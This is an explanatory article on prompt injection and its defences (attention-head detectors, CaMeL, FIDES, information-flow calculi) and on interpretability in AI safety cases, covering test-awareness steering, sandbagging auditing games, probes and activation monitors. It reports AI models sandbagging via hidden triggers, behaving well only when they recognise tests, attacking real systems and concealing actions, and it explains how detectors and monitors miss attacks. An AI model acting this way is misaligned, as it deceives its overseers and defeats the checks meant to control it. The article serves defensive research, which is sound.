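In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to read. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails, and one of them contains a command to forward the inbox to a stranger. The operator wants a security property that holds even when an adversary chooses the input: no text that an outsider can place in a document should make the assistant take an action its user didn't ask for.

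The attention formula lets a head read every earlier token, whoever wrote it, and the vectors the head compares contain no tamper-proof record of a token's author. Developers mark which part of a prompt comes from the user and train models to prioritize that part. But the marks affect attention only through what the model has learned to do with them, and an attacker's text can activate many of the same features as a genuine instruction.

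Blocking all attention to the email would prevent the attack but also the summary, because both require heads to move information from the email. Whether the model treats a sentence in the email as content or as a command depends on learned computation in the rest of the network.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into a form that expected data. Programmers now prevent it with parameterised queries, which make it impossible for the database to interpret the input as an instruction, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent protection. They "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". TechRadar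 reports that the NCSC official who wrote the warning thinks there may never be a similar fix.

### Watching attention heads for an attack

Even without a boundary, an attack might be visible in the attention patterns. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) compared how the last token of a prompt attends to the original instruction with and without an injected command. In some heads, attention moved from the instruction to the injected text. Types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the instruction. Hung and colleagues call this shift the distraction effect and built a detector on it.

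To find the relevant heads, they used 30 random sentences, with and without a simple injected command. They kept a head if its attention to the instruction satisfied

$$\mu_{\text{normal}} - 4\sigma_{\text{normal}} \;>\; \mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\sigma_{\text{attack}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the sentences. In Llama 3 8B, only about 0.3 percent of heads passed, which is about three out of 1,024. The detector then computes a focus score for each new prompt. In the version their published code uses, this is

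$$\text{FS} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \frac{A_h(I)}{A_h(I) + A_h(D)},$$

where $H$ is the set of chosen heads, and $A_h(I)$ and $A_h(D)$ are the attention that head $h$ gives from the last token to the instruction and to the data. A low score suggests an attack.

Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on two collections of short prompts, with five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Averaging over all of Llama 3's heads, instead of only the selected ones, lowered the score on one collection from 0.99 to 0.82.

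Hung and colleagues reported that the same heads work across datasets. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this on agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a bank account and read what the tools return. With heads chosen on the original type of sentence, the average AUROC over the same five models was:

| Test | AUROC |
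|---|---|
| Short prompts, as in the original study | 0.97 |
| Attacks on a simulated email assistant, from a competition | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent, with 17 kinds of tool | 0.72 |
| AgentDojo, with long tool outputs from a simulated bank and workplace chat | 0.57 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker was only slightly better than guessing. One reason is that attacks did not always draw attention away from the user's instruction. In the smallest model, about 42 percent of heads gave the instruction a larger share of their attention when an attack was present. Attention Tracker can't use these heads because it selects only those whose attention to the instruction falls during an attack.

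Kawasaki and Lee built an alternative that uses every head and learns the size and sign of each head's weight from examples. It scored 0.94 on new AgentDojo cases when trained on that benchmark, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on other data. In the smallest model, the weights learned from AgentDojo were almost unrelated to those learned from other data. AgentDojo supplied only 51 examples, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the distraction effect clearly isn't a universal sign of injection.

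The contestants who wrote the email attacks adapted them to an email assistant, and Kawasaki and Lee did not test attacks designed to defeat the detector itself. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that defences based on prompts or further training offer no formal guarantees and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. A detector based on attention is presumably vulnerable too, since nobody has shown that an injection must lower the focus score to succeed. Even if a detector misses only 5 percent of attacks, independently of each other, someone who sends 50 emails has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one through.

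Newer models resist many known attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5, with no other defence in place, obeyed none of the injected commands in 949 test cases. They warn against treating this as general robustness, because people who adapted their attacks during large-scale testing had found some that worked against every frontier model evaluated.

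### Guarantees from outside the model

The other approach accepts that an attacker may take control of whatever model reads the document, and limits what that model can do. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, proposed using two models, of which only one may call tools and only the other may read untrusted text. CaMeL, a system from 2025, develops this idea. Suppose a user asks it to send Julie a summary of the job applicants in a database:

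1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the data. It writes a short Python program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the records and writes the summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where every value came from, and can check each tool call against a policy before allowing it.

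If one of the records contains a command to email the data to a stranger, the second model may well obey it, but it can only write a strange summary, because the program contains no step that emails a stranger. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. The system can take only the actions in a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can select between branches already in the plan but can't add new ones. This argument doesn't depend on how any attention head works, and it would still hold if the attacker had written the second model.

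But the property applies to a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when several agents work together. In their experiment, a coordinating agent had one agent fetch the applicants' records and another notify Julie. Each ran its own copy of CaMeL. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the notifying agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. The planner then added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. As with the Needham–Schroeder protocol, every part worked as its designers had promised, but the attack used a case the promise didn't cover.

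They prove that this problem is general. If two or more such agents are arranged in a hierarchy, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and the agents can express ordinary plans, then some user request makes the system's actions depend on that data. An agent that reads the data can include it in a request to an agent below it, or return it to the agent above, which can include it in a later request.

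The repair sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On average across five models, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the repair. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the repair reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 points and a further 0.85 points.

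### Restricting where data can go

Control-flow integrity doesn't stop an attacker from altering the values inside a legitimate step, such as the account number in a payment. To prevent that, a system must also restrict the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that labels every value as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret. Anything computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted. A policy can then, for example, forbid a payment that depends on untrusted text.

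FIDES gives a model's reply the combined labels of everything the model read, because it has no precise way to trace which inputs influenced the reply. A reply that didn't depend on an email wouldn't need the email's label, but leaving the label off would require a proven bound on the email's influence, which an attention pattern doesn't provide.

Costa and colleagues show that such labels can enforce explicit secrecy, the property that secret data never flows directly into a public place. This property doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's actions. They consider a stronger property too restrictive because it would block almost any public action after the agent had read something secret.

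Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) argue in *The LLMbda Calculus* that tracking labels is easy to get wrong, and they found leaks in CaMeL's version. In a simplified form of one example, a program sets a public variable "rich" to true, then changes it to false if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. When the balance is high, "rich" stays public, so the program can email its value and reveal that the balance is high. In another leak, each blocked attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and because CaMeL retries outside its own tracking, an attacker could collect many bits.

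To rule out such mistakes, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved a stronger property, noninterference, with the proof checker Lean. For a program that always finishes, it says that

$$\Pr[\,o \mid s\,] = \Pr[\,o \mid s'\,]$$

for every public result $o$ and any two secrets $s$ and $s'$, so nobody can learn anything about the secret from the result. If the program may fail to finish, with probability $d$ for one secret and $d'$ for the other, the two distributions can differ by at most $(d + d')/2$. (The difference is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities.) The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while it runs, whatever the model replies. But a developer still has to label the sources correctly and put checks in the tools that act on the world.

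The banking part of AgentDojo, which has 16 tasks and nine attacks on each, gives a rough idea of the cost. The figures for FIDES and the undefended agent come from Costa and colleagues, who used GPT-4o. The rest come from Garby and colleagues, who used newer models and whose own agent is called Randori.

| System | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 98.8% | 48 of 144 |
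| FIDES, with policies | 52.5% | none |
| CaMeL, without policies | 66.7–70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, with policies | 37.5% | none of 588 |
| Randori, exceptions allowed | 64.6–75% | 2 of 1,296 |
| Randori, no exceptions | 54.2–62.5% | none of 864 |

On the four parts of AgentDojo, FIDES completed 41 to 59 percent of tasks with its policies on, while the undefended agent completed 70 to 98.8 percent. Better models narrow the gap, and on the travel tasks FIDES's completion rate rose from 41 to 68 percent when Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1.

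Randori's exceptions let the planner declare, before it sees any outside data, that a particular untrusted value may count as trusted. Both successful attacks used such an exception. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the limit of this type of defence, because the user did ask the agent to do what the document says. A defence that checks only where data came from must either allow this payment or refuse all such requests.

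Restricting data flow works against prompt injection because the restriction depends on where a text came from, which software outside the model can record. That record doesn't show whether a user's question is harmful. A person or a model has to judge that from what the question means, so the same method can't guarantee that a model refuses when it should.

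## What interpretability contributes to the case for deploying a model

Software outside a model can restrict where data goes, but someone still has to decide whether the model itself is safe enough to release. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, engineers make this kind of decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides one broad claim into narrower ones that evidence can support.

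Suppose a company wants to run a model as a coding agent on its own servers, and has to show that the agent won't do serious damage there. It could argue any of the following:

- The model can't do serious damage, because it fails tests of the skills it would need.
- The model doesn't try to, because it behaved well in tests that gave it the opportunity.
- If it did try, monitors and access controls would stop it in time.

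The first two arguments depend on tests that a model could undermine. It might fail the skill tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only because it recognises that it is in a test. Evidence from inside the model might reveal either problem. Mechanistic evidence can play five roles in a safety case, and they differ in how much of the model researchers have to understand:

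| Role | Example | Is partial understanding enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | Researchers discover that the model recognises tests | Yes, if they can confirm the fault in another way |
| Explaining an incident | Researchers work out why an agent deleted a file | Often, because they have only one event to explain |
| Raising or lowering confidence | An audit of the model's activations finds nothing suspicious | Yes, but a clean result is worth little if audits often miss faults |
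| Monitoring | A classifier reads activations during use and raises an alarm | Yes, if someone has measured how often it is wrong |
| Proving absence | The agent never attacks a server, whatever it reads | No |

Proving absence requires a bound on everything in the model that nobody has explained, and compact proofs have achieved this only for toy models.

### A scan before release

The most ambitious proposal is to make interpretability a standard test that a model must pass. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025), the chief executive of Anthropic, wants this test to have a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. Developers would use it as a doctor uses an MRI brain scan, to diagnose a problem, treat it and scan again. Amodei argues that behaviour alone can't settle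 whether a model is deceptive, because testing for that is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". Even if the company achieves this, some problems could go undetected, so a clean scan would raise confidence in a model without proving that it has no problems. Researchers have also mapped only part of what they would need to scan. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He doesn't yet propose that governments mandate such scans, because it isn't clear what a law should require.

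A case from 2025 gives the proposal some support. As Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers used a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents this recognition. They subtracted a multiple of it from the residual stream $h$ while the model took the tests:

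$$h' = h - \alpha v .$$

The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate without any awareness could be higher. Changing the residual stream may also have affected the model in other ways, so 8 percent isn't a reliable estimate of how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. But the result shows that the original 0 percent was poor evidence of good behaviour, and a safety case that relied on it would have lost one of its main supports.

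The researchers did not need to know which heads or circuits lead the model to recognise a test. Nanda (2025) noted in a talk about this case, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, a red team gives a model a fault, and a blue team tries to find it without being told what it is. Amodei describes a game at Anthropic in which the red team introduced a problem such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in tasks. Several blue teams found the problem, some with the help of interpretability tools.

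This is good evidence that the tools can help auditors find a fault, but not that auditors need them. In Marks and colleagues' (2025) research on this game, a method that needs no access to activations also looked very powerful. The auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. However, according to a comment on Nanda's criticism of the case for interpretability, nobody had put much effort into training that model to say reassuring things, whereas companies train their commercial models to present themselves well. Activations might therefore be more informative than answers in a commercial model, even if they weren't in the game.

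*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, designed by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. Each team had three or four people. The red team supplied five models and chose the tests, and the blue team had to identify which models were underperforming on purpose, and on which tests. The red team could also include harmless models made to look suspicious, to test whether the blue team would raise false alarms.

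Two of the five were sandbagging, and both came from the same Llama model with 70 billion parameters:

- Cedar did badly on many tests by imitating a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A string of otherwise unused tokens at the start of the prompt restored its full ability.
- Oak did badly only on hacking challenges, and only when the description of its tools was indented by the usual four spaces. With two spaces, it performed normally.

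The other three were harmless. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like an underperforming larger model.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect activations, but it couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly: Oak, whose score on the hacking challenges rose by 8 percentage points when the team changed the prompts. It was more than 90 percent confident that each of the harmless models was sandbagging, and put the probability that Cedar was sandbagging at 25 percent. The team wrote in its report, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

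The team did have better evidence about Cedar, from linear probes. A linear probe multiplies an activation vector $x$ by trained weights and adds a constant,

$$s = w \cdot x + b,$$

and a high score $s$ means that the activations resemble examples of some property, in this case deception. The probes indicated deception in Cedar on many tests. But double negatives could also set them off, and the team found it hard to decide what score should count as suspicious, or to check that the probes worked at all. It did not trust them enough to rely on them much.

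In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to sixteen correct answers per test, written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply after it was trained on a single example, and the team raised its estimate for Cedar to 96 percent and became less suspicious of Maple. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, and its estimate for Oak fell to 49 percent. The team's final score was two out of five.

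| Method | Access needed | Sandbagging models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and changing prompts | Inputs and outputs | Missed Cedar, suspected Oak | Wrongly suspected all three |
| Probes for deception | Activations | Indicated deception in Cedar | False alarms from double negatives |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Weights | Restored full performance in both | Sometimes raised scores too |
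| Training on answers from other tests | Weights | Did not reliably restore performance | Not a useful way to tell them apart |

The probes did better than the black-box methods, but the rules favoured them. The red team was allowed to train its models to defeat black-box methods but not detectors that read activations. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training against such detectors can succeed. They also tried sparse autoencoders, probes trained specifically for sandbagging, and adding noise to activations. These looked promising, but by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging. The study had only ten models, five of them from a trial game, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

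The most effective method was training, which does not reveal the mechanism. The company with the coding agent might not need to know whether its model is sandbagging. It could train a copy on a few correct answers from each skill test and base its safety case on the higher of the two models' scores. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, but warn that it may work less well on a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals than on one trained to respond to a password.

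### How much a clean result is worth

The value of an audit that finds nothing depends on how often it would have found a fault. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a fault before the audit, $d$ the probability that the audit detects a fault if there is one, and $f$ the probability of a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability of a fault is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)} .$$

Suppose the prior probability of a fault ($\pi$) is 10 percent, the probability of detecting a fault that is present ($d$) is 60 percent, and the false positive rate ($f$) is 20 percent. A clean result then lowers the probability of a fault only to about 5 percent. If $d$ were 99 percent, that probability would fall to about 0.1 percent. Auditing games can measure $d$ for faults that a red team plants, but faults that arise on their own in training may be easier or harder to find. A positive finding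 doesn't depend on $d$ in the same way, because researchers can investigate it further and confirm it.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once believed that interpretability could make safeguards highly reliable but no longer does. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda grants that a model could probably fake its behaviour more easily than its internal processing, but thinks it is a mistake to reject behavioural tests as unreliable without holding interpretability to the same standard. Features share dimensions, and the best tools for separating them make errors, so researchers can't be very confident in their conclusions even about a model that isn't hiding anything. Nanda doubts that either kind of method can make safeguards against superintelligence highly reliable, with perhaps a 99.9 percent chance of preventing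 a catastrophe. This is partly a forecast, and Nanda admits that new ways of training or studying models, or large numbers of AI researchers, could prove it wrong.

Amodei and Nanda partly agree. Amodei doesn't claim that a scan would find every fault, and Nanda thinks interpretability still improves safeguards. They disagree about whether a scan could become reliable enough for a developer to depend on.

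One reader commenting on Nanda's post suggested a way to deal with what researchers might miss. If they understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deceptive circuit it contained. Another reader replied that no explanation so far comes close to that figure, even for small parts of a model. For example, the readable stand-in that Ameisen and colleagues built often gave a different output from the original on the test prompts. A third commenter doubted that even 99.9 percent would be safe, because many rules that each make sense might combine in unexpected ways.

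Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They also list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety. The sandbagging game is one of the few direct tests of the question. Its auditors had useful white-box evidence but still recommended the wrong model.

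### From complete explanations to practical tools

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that the field's useful results had come from a very incomplete understanding of networks, and that near-complete understanding still seemed far away. The team now chooses tasks that resemble a real safety problem and give objective feedback, and starts with the simplest method that might work.

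Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. They spent much of 2024 on these autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately one reproduced activations with a given number of active features. But they couldn't say how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. They learned more by testing a specific prediction, that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe. The classifier mostly did no better.

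One critic objected in a comment that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that demanding practical results discourages such discoveries. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from many smaller improvements, and that these can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't rule out that the more ambitious approach could succeed with enough time. Their argument is strongest for people who have to decide about models now, since they can't base a safety case on an explanation that nobody has found yet.

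A companion post from Google DeepMind describes interpretability as good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise". It therefore recommends using it to investigate single incidents. Suppose an agent adds a security hole to the code that monitors it. If the agent did this deliberately, the developer has a serious problem that could affect everything else it does. If it misunderstood the task, clearer instructions may be enough. Researchers can collect evidence for each explanation by changing the agent's instructions, rerunning it from different points in its reasoning, or suppressing a feature. They only have to explain this incident, not show that the model never schemes.

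Investigations of this kind have since become more urgent. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks, towards safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Finding out why often requires knowing what the model represented about its situation when it acted, for example whether it took a real server for part of a simulation.

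The other main reason to use interpretability is that models' written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. People can often see what a model is planning by reading what it writes before it answers. In 2025, Nanda considered this a more obvious first choice than interpretability for early powerful systems, although a commenter warned that future models might reason in ways nobody could read. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, the best black-box evidence will become weaker, and safety cases will have to rely more on activations.

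### Monitors that read activations

A white-box monitor checks a model's activations while people use it. Linear probes are the simplest example. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called them "a really simple, really boring technique" that works. They need very little extra compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed. A probe on a vector of 8,000 entries needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 70 billion.

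Google DeepMind suggests using probes as the first of several layers. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, ten of them harmful, and a probe catches nine of the ten but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It flags about 10,000 actions, only nine of them harmful. A slower and more expensive monitor then has to examine about 1 percent of the actions instead of all of them, and interpretability tools can help explain the hardest cases. But the harmful action that the probe missed never reaches the second layer.

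Anthropic already runs white-box monitors in production. Lindsey's team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms but has made more progress with tools that translate internal activity into text, and some of the monitors are based on these tools. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In the coding agent example, they could support the claim that someone would notice an attack, but the company would still need access controls that work if an attack goes undetected.

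The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also urges caution about monitoring in general, because many of the techniques are new and their effectiveness is not yet well understood. A safety case that relies on a monitor therefore needs measurements of the monitor's misses and false alarms on the kind of work the model will do. Measurements from easier data could badly mislead a company, as Attention Tracker's poor results on agents showed.

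### When imperfect evidence adds up

The main objection to demanding guarantees from interpretability is that behavioural tests don't provide them either. Developers release models based on tests that cover a tiny share of possible inputs, so rejecting interpretability evidence just because it is incomplete would be inconsistent. Nanda accepts this and recommends combining many imperfect methods, with interpretability as a source of "de-correlated signal", meaning evidence that is wrong in different cases from the other methods.

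How much a second method adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Let the two methods miss a fault with probabilities $m_1$ and $m_2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)} .$$

If two methods each miss 10 percent of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1 percent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 5.5 percent. If the methods always miss the same faults, together they still miss 10 percent, so the second method adds nothing.

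Two methods that each wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless models will both flag 0.25 percent of them if their errors are independent, but 5 percent if they make the same errors. Agreement between two methods is therefore strong evidence only when different things mislead them.

In the sandbagging game, transcript analysis missed Cedar while the deception probes detected it, so the white-box evidence added something. But the red team's harmless habits made transcripts look suspicious, and one of them, the double negatives, also triggered the probes. An auditor who treated these two warnings as independent would have become more confident in a false accusation.

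Developers can also create shared failures themselves. If they scan a model and then train it until the scan is clean, as in Amodei's comparison with medicine, they may remove the fault or leave a version of it that the scan can't detect. Keeping some detectors out of training for a final check would help distinguish these outcomes. But if developers return to training each time the held-out detectors find something, those detectors gradually lose their independence too.

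Even independent methods leave some faults that an attacker, or a model trying to avoid detection, might look for. For the coding agent, a second probe trained on the same examples would probably add less protection than a rule, enforced outside the model, that blocks the agent from reaching important servers. The rule could still fail, for example if someone configured it wrongly, but a model can't get past it just by producing activations that look harmless.
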